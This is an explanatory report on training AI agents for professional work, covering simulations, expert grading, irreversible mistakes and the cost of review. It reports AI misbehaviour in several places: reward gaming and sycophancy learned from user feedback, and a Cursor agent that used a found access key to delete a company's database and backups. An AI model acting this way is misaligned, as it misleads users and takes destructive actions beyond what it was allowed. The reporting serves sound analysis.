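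Good working habits may carry over best from one kind of work to another. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and calendars, but no programming. Its score on a difficult software engineering test rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test of its own work nearly doubled. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained another model on 1,700 coding tasks and similarly concluded that it had learned "a way of finishing work" more than any new knowledge.

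Both studies come from Surge AI, which sells training material to AI developers. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a companion to the office study, notes that the result is based on one full training run. Programs also graded the work in both training and testing. The habits would still be useful for the lease memo, because a more careful model would read every clause and confirm that each cited case exists, but they would not help it decide how much risk the tenant should accept.

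### Learning from records and reactions

A model can learn to imitate the huge numbers of memos, diagnoses and reports that professionals produce. OpenAI reportedly also expects to train on recordings of people's daily work. But imitation alone has done poorly so far. In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model that learned from expert answers scored 20.4%, below every version that practised and had its answers graded, including the one graded with a crude mark out of ten.

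Learning from recordings of experts also works less well on long tasks, because a recording shows only what the expert did in the situations the expert reached. If a model has a 2% chance of straying from the expert's path at each step, it has only a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without straying, and once it strays, the recording doesn't show what to do next. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) deals with this by letting the model stray, collecting successful ways to finish from there, and training the model on them. On a test of everyday computer use, this raised three models' success rates from just over 30% to more than 50%. But the method still needs a way to check that each continuation succeeded, and according to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), real desktop software rarely provides a reliable sign that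 a task is complete.

Users' reactions are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect, but they measure satisfaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model trained to attract "love" reactions. People tend to leave these reactions at the end of a conversation, and the share of the model's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

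Flattery is a harder problem than stray goodbyes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that the tendency to tell people what they want to hear comes from human preferences, so a reward model that predicted those preferences perfectly would still encourage it. The tenant may well prefer a memo that approves of leaving. People often hire experts because they cannot judge the advice themselves, so the more expertise a question requires, the less their reactions show whether the advice is good.

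### Will everything become checkable?

One view is that checkability affects only the order in which AI learns kinds of work. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an article from an investment firm, describes start-ups that are trying to make answers about tax, law and health care formally provable, and others that run laboratory experiments and use the results as scores. A field becomes checkable once someone formalises it in this way. The success with fiction also supports this view.

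Its supporters have doubts too. Wing quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who is 90% sure that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Motwani and colleagues also report a widening gap between models' performance on checkable work and on open-ended work.

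The opposing view is that some professional judgement will stay contested because experts disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to use the same rubric to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. The sample was small, and the psychiatrists judged single replies without the history they would normally have. But their disagreement followed from coherent views about treatment, so clearer instructions might not remove it.

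Whether disagreement between experts limits training depends on its cause. Suppose one of two memos really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability *q*. Two experts then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals the 71% agreement in GDPval when *q* is about 0.82. A perfect judge would then agree with any one expert 82% of the time, more often than the experts agree with each other. A majority vote of nine experts would pick the better memo about 99% of the time, so developers can remove this kind of disagreement by paying more experts to judge each pair. *FinTrace* (2026) may show the effect, since its judge agreed with the experts' consensus on the quality of financial answers more closely (0.72) than the experts agreed with each other (0.57).

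If the experts belong to different schools of thought, the calculation no longer applies. Adding more psychiatrists would only show which school has more members on the panel. Averaging their answers can be even worse, because a reply halfway between urging someone to call an ambulance and gently keeping them talking may be one that no psychiatrist would recommend.

An experiment could help decide between the two views. Psychiatrists from each school would write their own rubric, and developers would train one model on each. Other psychiatrists would compare the models' replies without knowing which was which, then compare them again after learning how the patients fared. If psychiatrists from every school came to prefer the same model, their disagreement would have been about facts that better checks can settle. If each school still preferred its own model, developers would have no common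 score to train on.

AI could enter psychiatry even with the second result. Psychiatrists already treat patients without agreeing on these questions, and a clinic could train a model on the approach it follows. Someone would still have to choose the approach, and a higher score for the model would not show that they had chosen well.

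## How closely must a simulation match the real job?

Even with an excellent checker, a model can learn the wrong job if the simulation leaves out important parts of the real work. Suppose a developer wants a model to chase unpaid invoices, and builds a simulated office where every invoice is correct and every customer pays after one polite reminder. The model will soon get full marks, then struggle with the first real customer who disputes a bill. The simulation needs to include disputes, though it can omit details that don't affect the work, such as how the office looks.

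A training environment has to reproduce the parts of a job that affect its outcome, including the vague instructions and incomplete records that real work often starts with. Turing, a company that supplies training data, built calendar tasks for testing agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on roughly 90% of these tasks when the instructions gave each calendar's exact identifier, but on only about 40% when the instructions described the calendars in ordinary language.

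The environment also needs the right tools. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) compared training in the environments of the time to learning to program without internet access or standard software. One connection to the messaging program Slack, for instance, lacked search and notifications. Other people's responses matter too. A customer who receives a payment reminder may ignore it, promise to pay, or produce a receipt.

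Finally, actions in a simulation need to have the effects they would have in the real application. In *Echoverse*, a Microsoft project that builds simulated applications, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) require a sent message to reach its recipient and a cancelled meeting to disappear from both calendars. They call an environment deep if a model can complete every workflow it is meant to teach, with effects precise enough to check. By this standard, a copy of a holiday-rental site with many pages is still shallow if users can't set the number of guests, but it can safely omit features that no task uses.

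### Which jobs can a computer simulate well?

Software engineering has the best simulations because they can often use the real program and tools. A code sandbox is an isolated copy of both, where tests run just as they do for an engineer. The match is less exact for large systems. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), from LinkedIn, used 1,000 real problems, and its environment had to handle slow builds that failed or timed out. A sandbox also lacks the load that millions of users put on a live system.

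Circuit simulators use models of a design's components to calculate how it will behave, and they are accurate as long as those models are. Computing every detail of the turbulence around a whole aircraft would take far too long, so aerodynamic simulators approximate it, and manufacturers still rely on wind tunnels and test flights.

Simulated offices can copy software closely, but they copy people less well. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simulated customer-support company with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of different kinds. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the training-data company Mercor, describes a simulated legal workplace. To help build it, lawyers from top firms outlined the emails and files of a project they had worked on. Foody says most people tell him that 60% or 70% of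 their tasks involve other people, but he estimates that about 1% of AI tests measure such work. Both figures are informal, but the gap is plausible.

Clients and patients are harder to simulate accurately because no known equations describe how a person will react. Developers usually have a language model play these roles.

Markets are even harder to simulate. E.env, a start-up, builds trading environments from real market data. But past prices show what happened without the model's trades, and a large order would have moved the price and changed what other traders did. E.env also points out that successful trading makes markets more efficient, so a profitable strategy may soon stop working. No simulator can reliably predict how a patient or a cell culture will respond to a new drug. Tomei and Klein Teeselink rank microbiologists and chief executives high on exposure to language models but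 low on how feasible reinforcement learning would be. They attribute such gaps partly to settings that are hard to simulate.

### Why longer jobs need better simulators

Small inaccuracies add up over a long job. Suppose that at each step a simulation has a 1% chance of departing from reality, perhaps because a simulated supplier accepts an order that a real one would query. The chance of at least one departure in *n* steps is

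*1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>*

which is about 10% for 10 steps and 63% for 100.

The same figure limits how wrong a success rate measured in simulation can be. If an agent does the simulated job and the real job side by side, the two runs are identical until the first departure, so one can succeed and the other fail only if there is a departure. The two success rates can therefore differ by at most the share of runs that contain one. If an agent succeeds in 80% of simulated runs, its real success rate on a 10-step job must be between about 70% and 90%. On a 100-step job it could be between about 17% and 100%, which is too wide to be useful. To cut the margin for 100 steps to 10 percentage points, the developer would have to reduce departures to about one step in 950.

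The actual error is usually smaller than this limit, since many departures make no difference and agents can recover from others. But training can make departures more common. If simulated customers accept any excuse for a late delivery, training will reward the model for making excuses, and it will make more of them. The model will then encounter the situations that the simulator gets wrong more often, so an error rate measured before training no longer applies.

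This matters more as developers move to longer tasks. Tasks in Echoverse's ten full applications often take five to thirty actions. Foody says agents mostly don't train on work that takes a person more than ten hours, and he expects developers to want tasks of 100 or even 1,000 hours.

### What a simulated job costs

Better simulations cost more, and a sizeable industry now sells them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe several kinds of builder, including specialised start-ups, older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge AI, AI developers' own teams, and software companies that help build environments around their products. Mechanize, the company Erdil and colleagues write for, sells environments for software engineering. Website copies are a common product, and the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI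 bought hundreds of them to train an agent. Developers also pay for individual tasks, each with its own grader, and for the computing needed to practise them, which Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) tried to forecast in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*.

| Item | Approximate cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
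| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Computing used to train on one task | $2,400 (2025 forecast) | Erdil and colleagues |

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. They assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each producing 500,000 tokens (pieces of text) at $15 per million. The computing then costs $480, or $2,400 if the task is used in five training runs. They argue that buying a poor task for $100 would waste this far more expensive computing. Foody has since quoted $2,000 for a legal task, within a range of $50 to $10,000, so the prediction looks about right for the more demanding work. He also says that some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month, which would cost $100 million at $2,000 each. Foody and Mechanize both sell environments,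 so they benefit if developers believe that expensive tasks are worth the money.

Total spending is also large. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, though they expect computing to remain a far bigger expense. In October 2026 the start-up Plato raised $16 million to pay professionals to recreate their own jobs in fields such as accounting and healthcare administration (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). That month another company, micro1, said it would spend $1 billion on company data for similar environments.

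These prices affect which fields come next. A $300,000 copy of an office program is expensive for one profession but cheap if accountants, lawyers and recruiters all use it. Developers therefore have a reason to start with jobs that share software.

Automation may also make environments much cheaper to build. *AgentMercury* (2026) presents a system that generated 4,783 business environments covering 14 industries. Training a model on records of how the system built them raised the model's success rate at building working environments from 3.3% to 83.3%. However, a working environment may still not match the real job closely. A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many website copies are buggy and useless because their makers had AI write them carelessly.

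### Simulated customers are easier to please

The best comparison of simulated and real people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks. The same customer-service agent served them all. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with some of the strongest.

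The simulated customers were too helpful. Only 1% of messages from GPT-4o, a widely used model, were short, compared with 29% of people's messages, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. The models also volunteered more details at once and complained less when something went wrong. By contrast, the agent did worse with four models built specifically to imitate people than it did with people, probably because those models had trouble following the task instructions. The people in the study were playing a part, and real customers with their own money at stake might be less patient. Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical settings, so their study is weak evidence about simulated patients.

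Simulations can underestimate or overestimate how well an agent does with real customers, so making every simulated customer less cooperative would not fix the errors. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) sorted retail tasks by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated customer. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. It succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation predicted its success less accurately for the second group.

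Poor simulations of people also make training less useful. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained with a model told to play a user won 51% of comparisons with the original, no better than chance. One trained with a model built from real users' messages won 58%. On a separate test, the second assistant's advantage was largest in creative writing and too small to be statistically significant in mathematics and coding. This fits the idea that accurate simulation of people matters most when success depends on what a particular person wants.

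Developers can't yet rely on standard tests to find bad simulated users. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as giving the user the wrong goal. Four existing sets of tests each caught at most six, and some of their overall scores were higher for users instructed to accept broken work. The team's own new set of tests caught all ten, but the team knew which faults to look for.

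### Does simulated practice help with real work?

Published comparisons of the same agent in a mock office and a real one are scarce, so some of the best evidence comes from live websites. Pandya and colleagues trained two copies of a model to use a recipe site and a site for AI developers. One practised on short, self-contained tasks in shallow copies of the sites. The other practised in deep copies, where early choices affected later steps. They then tested both on the live sites:

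| Training | Recipe site | AI developers' site |
|---|---|---|
| None in these copies | 80% | 48% |
| Shallow copies | 75% | 48% |
| Deep copies | 85% | 65% |

The fall from 80% to 75% is weak evidence for the team's suggestion that training in a shallow environment can be worse than no training. Each site had only a few dozen test tasks, so the fall represents about two tasks and could easily be chance. The improvement on the developers' site represents about six tasks and is better evidence, particularly because the model trained in deep copies also ran out of steps less often there.

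A simulation can also provide better training than the real environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates software environments by predicting how they will respond to an agent's actions. Agents that practised searching in this simulation did better than agents that practised with a live search engine, provided developers added difficulties that seldom arise in reality. The skills carried over to real searches even though some of the simulated worlds were fictional, so simulations for search can use invented facts as long as the difficulties are realistic. This is less encouraging for work such as medicine, where an invented drug response could teach the model something false.

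### Ways to narrow the gap

One approach is to vary the simulator so that the model cannot rely on the quirks of a single version. Pandya and colleagues' model often failed to choose dates on unfamiliar calendars and struggled with complicated search filters, so they built 100 versions of a date picker and 200 of a filter page. After practising on them, the model improved from 34.0% to 57.3% on types of date picker it had never seen, and from 62.8% to 84.8% on new filter pages. On a broad test of live websites, its score rose from 29.5% to 34.3%. This gain was smaller partly because the live test covers many other skills, but it also shows why a rise in a simulated score poorly predicts improvement on the job.

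Another approach is to calibrate the simulator with real data. Suh and colleagues did this by training simulated users on real messages. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, also used people's own accounts of what they were thinking during conversations. The team trained its simulated user to show 13 common behaviours, including changing requirements partway through and failing to answer questions. Agents that practised with it did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents that had practised with GPT-5.5, but the comparison did not include real people.

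Telling a model to behave more like a person may not be enough to make it realistic. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this in a small experiment, some habits became more realistic, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Recordings of real work could help simulate more than conversation, since they show how tasks begin and what interrupts them. Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that Meta has begun recording employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents.

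Developers can also repair a simulator when a model's failures reveal a fault. In one of the Echoverse applications, people could easily set the number of guests for a booking, but agents could not do so reliably. Every booking that depended on this control failed, and a model trained on those failures might have learned to avoid a feature that worked for people. In another experiment, repairing one environment raised the score of the model trained in it from 16.2% to 38.5%.

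The most direct remedy is to finish training on real work, after simulation has removed the most basic mistakes. Plato plans to have agents gather experience on real tasks. Pandya and colleagues explain that this cannot replace simulation for most office software, because each attempt changes a real account that nobody can reset, and websites limit automated traffic. Real work may therefore be best for the last and smallest part of training.

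### Would a more capable model need less practice?

Developers may not need a faithful simulation of every profession if models' general ability improves enough. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, expect models trained across thousands of varied environments to adapt quickly to new tasks. They compare this with GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do many tasks without special training because it had learned from so much text. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a model released in 2025, practised on mathematics problems that would take a person about six years to do. They think this kind of general ability will require tasks that would take a person roughly 10,000 years.

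Early results give this view some support. After the Corecraft model practised in the simulated customer-support company, its pass rate on new tasks there rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its scores on three outside tests rose by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points. The models trained in AgentMercury's business environments also improved at coding and scientific computing. But the outside tests are mostly simulations or exercises too, and one of Corecraft's three also involves serving retail customers. The results show that skills carry over between artificial settings, but don't establish that they carry over to a real job.

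Good working habits may carry over to a new job, as the experiments with office work suggested. General ability helps less with facts that a model can only discover on the job, such as which customer always pays late and which will leave after a second reminder. A capable new employee also has to learn these facts at work, and Erdil and colleagues expect that models trained in rich enough environments will be able to do the same. Accurate simulation would then matter less, but real customers would have to put up with the model's mistakes while it learned.

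## What changes when mistakes cannot be undone?

Some mistakes a model makes on real work are much easier to fix than others. If an agent sends a payment reminder to a customer who has already paid, the firm can apologise, but if the agent attaches another customer's accounts to the reminder, the firm cannot undo the disclosure.

How reversible a mistake is depends on how soon someone notices it, what the repair costs, and what damage remains afterwards. These can differ widely within a single piece of work:

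| Mistake in | When people usually notice | Repair | Damage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code change, before release | Within minutes, if there are good tests | Restore the previous version | Almost none |
| A draft contract | At the next review | Edit the text | None before signature |
| A filed tax return | Months or years later, if at all | File an amended return | Interest and perhaps a penalty |
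| An executed trade | Within seconds or by the end of the day | Make the opposite trade | Fees and any change in price |
| A sent email | When the sender rereads it or the recipient replies | Send a correction | The recipient still knows what it said |
| A surgical cut | At once, or days later when complications appear | Operate again | Injury, and sometimes death |

Reversibility is a matter of degree. A trader who spots a wrong order within seconds can sell the shares again, but perhaps not at the same price. A mistake in a tax return can stay hidden for years and still be fairly cheap to settle. *POLAR* (2026), which presents a system for preventing harmful actions by agents, scores actions on a scale of reversibility. An action with an exact inverse gets full credit, and one that people can only partly compensate for gets less. An action that is reversible within limits, such as a deadline,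 keeps its credit only while those limits hold.

Repair also gets harder as other people act on the mistake. In experiments with files, databases and web browsers, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found that recovery depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since. A shop that restores yesterday's copy of its customer database, for example, loses today's orders.

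### How often can a model be wrong?

Suppose a firm gains *V* each time it delegates a task to AI, before counting the cost of errors. People catch a share *r* of the errors in time and repair each one at a cost of *c*. Every other error causes a loss of *L*. An average error then costs *rc + (1 − r)L*, and delegation pays if the error rate is below

*V / (rc + (1 − r)L)*

The figures below are illustrative, with a gain of $100 per task throughout:

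| Situation | Errors caught in time (*r*) | Repair (*c*) | Loss otherwise (*L*) | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office task | 95% | $200 | $5,000 | 23% |
| Same task, cheaper repair | 95% | $100 | $5,000 | 29% |
| Same task, fewer errors caught | 50% | $200 | $5,000 | 3.8% |
| Grave loss, most errors caught | 95% | $200 | $1 million | 0.2% |
| Grave loss, no errors caught | 0% | – | $1 million | 0.01% |

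A model that is wrong one time in five is worth using for the first task, but for the last task it is worth using only if it is wrong no more than once in 10,000 attempts. In the office task, halving the cost of repair makes little difference, but catching fewer errors makes a large difference.

When the tolerable error rate is low, it is also much harder to show that a model meets it. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 23%, a firm needs 12 trials in a row without an error. To be equally confident that it is below 0.01%, the firm needs about 30,000. If the task is surgery, each real trial puts a patient at risk. Simulated trials help only if the model's error rate in simulation matches its real one to within hundredths of a percentage point.

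The formula so far ignores human error. If the people who now do the task make the same kinds of mistake at a rate of *h*, and the mistakes cost as much, the highest tolerable rate becomes

*h + V / (rc + (1 − r)L)*

For the task with a $1 million loss, if experts are wrong 0.5% of the time, a model can be wrong 0.51% of the time. As the loss grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the model has to be at least as reliable as the experts. Irreversible work therefore doesn't require a perfect model, although people may demand one. The formula assumes the firm cares only about averages. A small practice that a single $1 million loss would bankrupt should be more cautious, and a firm whose customers bear the loss may be less cautious than it should be.

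### Why it can pay to wait

A firm that could profitably delegate a task today may do better to wait until next year. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the underlying point in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), about whether to develop a natural area. Development cannot be undone, but people who wait can still build later, when they know more about what the area is worth. A slightly higher expected benefit is therefore not enough to justify building now. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended this reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that spends money it cannot recover gives up the option of waiting for better information, and should count the value of that option as part of the cost.

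Suppose a hospital could replace the specialists who read its scans with a model. The model has a 60% chance of working well and saving $10 million, and a 40% chance of working badly and costing $10 million, because the specialists will have left for other jobs. Acting now is worth 0.6 × $10 million − 0.4 × $10 million, or $2 million on average. If the hospital waits a year to see how the model does elsewhere, it loses $2 million of the possible savings but can avoid the bad outcome. Waiting is worth 0.6 × $8 million, or $4.8 million on average.

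Now suppose the hospital could rehire its specialists quickly and limit the loss to $1 million. Acting now would be worth 0.6 × $10 million − 0.4 × $1 million, or $5.6 million, so the hospital should start immediately. The model is equally good in both cases, which is one reason to expect AI to spread first through work that people can easily take back from it.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the hospital learns something in the meantime, and if every hospital waits, none will learn how the model performs on real patients. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If the model would have found cancers that the specialists missed, some patients will die because the hospital waited.

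### What agents do now

So far, AI agents mostly take actions that people can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the calls, and nearly half of all calls were for software engineering.

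These figures come from one provider's customers, and Claude classified the actions. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. Some of the actions were tests with no real effects. Because the study sampled actions instead of whole jobs, work with many small steps, such as repeated edits to code, had more influence on the results.

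Even a small share of irreversible actions can affect many jobs. If these actions were spread evenly, a third of jobs with 50 actions would include at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, which would make the true share of jobs lower. But a job's only irreversible action can be its most important one, as when an agent reads 99 documents and then sends a binding offer.

The low figure is consistent with firms delegating reversible work first, but doesn't establish that they do. Programming also has quick checks and good simulations, and human experts probably spend most of their day on reversible actions too.

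The same study gives better evidence about how people supervise agents when mistakes are easy to undo. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. Anthropic cautions that harder tasks and the product's default settings may explain part of the change. This style of supervision suits code because a programmer who steps in a minute late can usually restore the old version, whereas a surgeon may not be able to save the patient after the same delay.

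### Self-driving cars

Most people learn to drive in months, far less time than medicine or law takes, but driving is the best-documented case of AI taking over work in which a mistake can kill. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its first driverless service to the public in 2020. Much of those eleven years went into making the cars able to drive, so the risk of fatal mistakes doesn't explain the whole delay.

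By October 2026 the service operated in 15 American cities, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In California alone it completed 1.53 million rides that September, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The service has also been expensive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

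The best independent evidence on safety is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group. Driverless-car companies must report far smaller incidents than ordinary drivers do, so the researchers kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

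Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths over 270 million miles up to June 2026. The company has an interest in favorable numbers, but IIHS found a nearly identical 81% reduction in injury crashes.

Establishing results like these takes a lot of driving. Based on the IIHS figures, people have one such crash about every 250,000 miles. Even a car that never crashed would have to drive about 750,000 miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it has such crashes less often than people do. For a kind of crash a hundred times rarer, it would need 75 million miles.

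Waymo limits the harm from mistakes by expanding in stages. In July 2026, it was preparing to remove the specialist from behind the wheel in four new cities, with only employees as passengers at first. In Houston, it carried more than 100,000 people from a waiting list over about six months before it let anyone book a ride. It tests freeway driving separately.

A good average record doesn't rule out dangerous gaps. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, state officials said three cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was controlling traffic. The state called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", though Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. Days later the company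 recalled its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Unlike one human driver's misreading of a road closure, a software fault may affect every car that runs the same software.

Waymo can correct that software in all its cars at once, an advantage over retraining thousands of drivers, but a correction may not work. Waymo said that by 17 November 2025 it had fully deployed a fix for cars that drove past stopped school buses. A year later, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the federal road safety regulator began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave.

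Driverless cars show that AI can take over work on a large scale even when mistakes cannot be undone. Two things helped that other fields may lack. Human drivers crash often enough for a machine to improve on them, and a wealthy company was willing to pay for years of evidence before it earned much.

### Building in a way back

People can often make an action more reversible by changing how they organise the work. The main methods affect different parts of the delegation rule:

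- **Drafts** leave the final step to a person. An agent writes the email, and an employee reads it and presses send, which raises the share of errors caught in time.
- **Staging** means trying a change on a separate copy of a system before applying it to the real one, so that people can find a fault while it is still harmless.
- **Holds** delay an action. If a bank transfer leaves the next morning instead of immediately, someone has a night to notice that the amount is wrong.
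- **Staged release** limits the loss. If a company shows a faulty price list to 1% of its customers first, an error that would have cost $1 million may cost about $10,000. With no errors caught in time and a gain of $100, the tolerable error rate rises from 0.01% to 1%.
- **Rollback** restores an earlier state, so that an error which would have caused a large loss needs only a repair.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents keep a log with an undo button for each reversible action, save regular copies of their work, and offer a dry run that shows what a plan would change. When an action cannot be undone, the software should make that clear and offer the next best thing, such as a follow-up to a mistaken email.

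Software engineering has many of these protections, including version control, which keeps every earlier version of a program. Some are choices that other professions could copy. TinyFish's *Commit distance* points out that the agent on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, cannot by default merge its own changes into a project. Administrators can turn off some of these restrictions, so a programming team can also make its work less reversible.

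Asking for approval only before actions that are hard to undo can add protection without many interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that works this way on records of 2,158 agent runs. In 29 of those runs, an attack had succeeded and they could trace it to a particular action. The guard would have stopped all 29 actions for approval, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data would have stopped 18. The guard added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs.

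Knowing which actions to stop is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings differed from the labels that came with the tools for 118 of 481 tools. Their ratings may be wrong too, since only 75 of the 148 ratings that a reviewer approved with AI help matched theirs.

There is also little research on repairing agents' mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. Even fewer could undo effects outside the agent's own memory, such as a payment. An agent also has to record what each action affects at the time, because that information may not be available later.

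In April 2026, an agent from the coding tool Cursor deleted the database of the start-up PocketOS's live customer system, along with its backups, according to Smith (2026) in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*. The agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code and used it to reach the database. Programming mistakes are among the easiest to undo in expert work, but this agent could reach both the data and the backups. A read-only key, a required approval before deletion, or a backup in a separate account could each have limited the damage.

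### Isn't most expert work only a draft?

Much expert work can be corrected before it has irreversible effects. A contract binds nobody until the parties sign it, a building plan does no harm until someone builds from it, and a prescription has no effect until the patient takes the drug. Even surgeons spend many hours on notes, scans and plans that others can correct. If AI does the preparation and an expert takes the final step, irreversibility may protect much less expert work from automation than it seems to. This suggests that AI could take over most of the tasks in a profession while people keep the few that commit someone to a result.

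Expert review of AI drafts works only if the expert finds the mistakes before signing, and small ones can build up. Suppose a company signs 1,000 AI-drafted contracts a year, and 2% of them contain a mistake that the reviewing lawyer misses. That adds 20 hidden mistakes a year. If the company discovers a tenth of those left from earlier years each year, it will have about 82 after five years, and the number will eventually approach 200. The lawyer could easily have corrected the drafts, but changing a signed contract requires the other party's consent.

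Lawyers who draft contracts separately tend to make different mistakes, while a model may put the same faulty clause into hundreds of contracts. A single court ruling could then make all of them costly at once. But a company that finds one copy can search for the rest, which is harder when every mistake is different.

A lawyer's signature protects a company only to the extent that the lawyer reads the contract, and a lawyer who has approved several hundred sound contracts may start to skim.

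## When does checking AI's work cost more than it saves?

A lawyer who reads every clause of an AI-drafted contract may take almost as long as she would have taken to write it, so the firm may gain very little from the draft.

Suppose a person needs *H* minutes to do a task and *R* minutes to review AI's version, and does the task from scratch whenever that version is unacceptable. If the chance of an acceptable version is *p*, delegation takes an average of *R + (1 − p)H* minutes. That is less than *H* only when

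*R < pH*

If a report takes two hours to write and the model's version is acceptable 60% of the time, using the model saves time only if the review takes less than 0.6 × 120 = 72 minutes. This assumes that the person writes the report from scratch whenever the model's version is unacceptable. The average total time is then 78 minutes with a 30-minute review, which saves 42 minutes, but 138 minutes with a 90-minute review, which is longer than working alone.

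When checking takes almost no time, even a poor model can be useful. If a proof would take a mathematician two hours and a computer can check it, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts still saves time, provided the mathematician spends less than 72 seconds on each attempt.

At the other extreme, Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, gives the example of finding one number from a particular table in each of a million PDF files. To confirm an answer, a person has to open the file and find the number, which is the whole task. *R* is then nearly equal to *H*, and checking every answer saves time only if the model is almost always right. The firm could check a random sample instead. If it finds 4 errors in 400 files, roughly 1% of the answers are probably wrong, which may be fine for calculating an average but not for billing a million customers. Yang also puts translation in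 this category, but less convincingly, because a bilingual reader can compare a translation with the original without translating the text again.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. If the person reviewing the two-hour reports wrongly rejects a fifth of the acceptable ones, *p* effectively falls from 0.6 to 0.48, and the limit on review time falls from 72 minutes to about 58.

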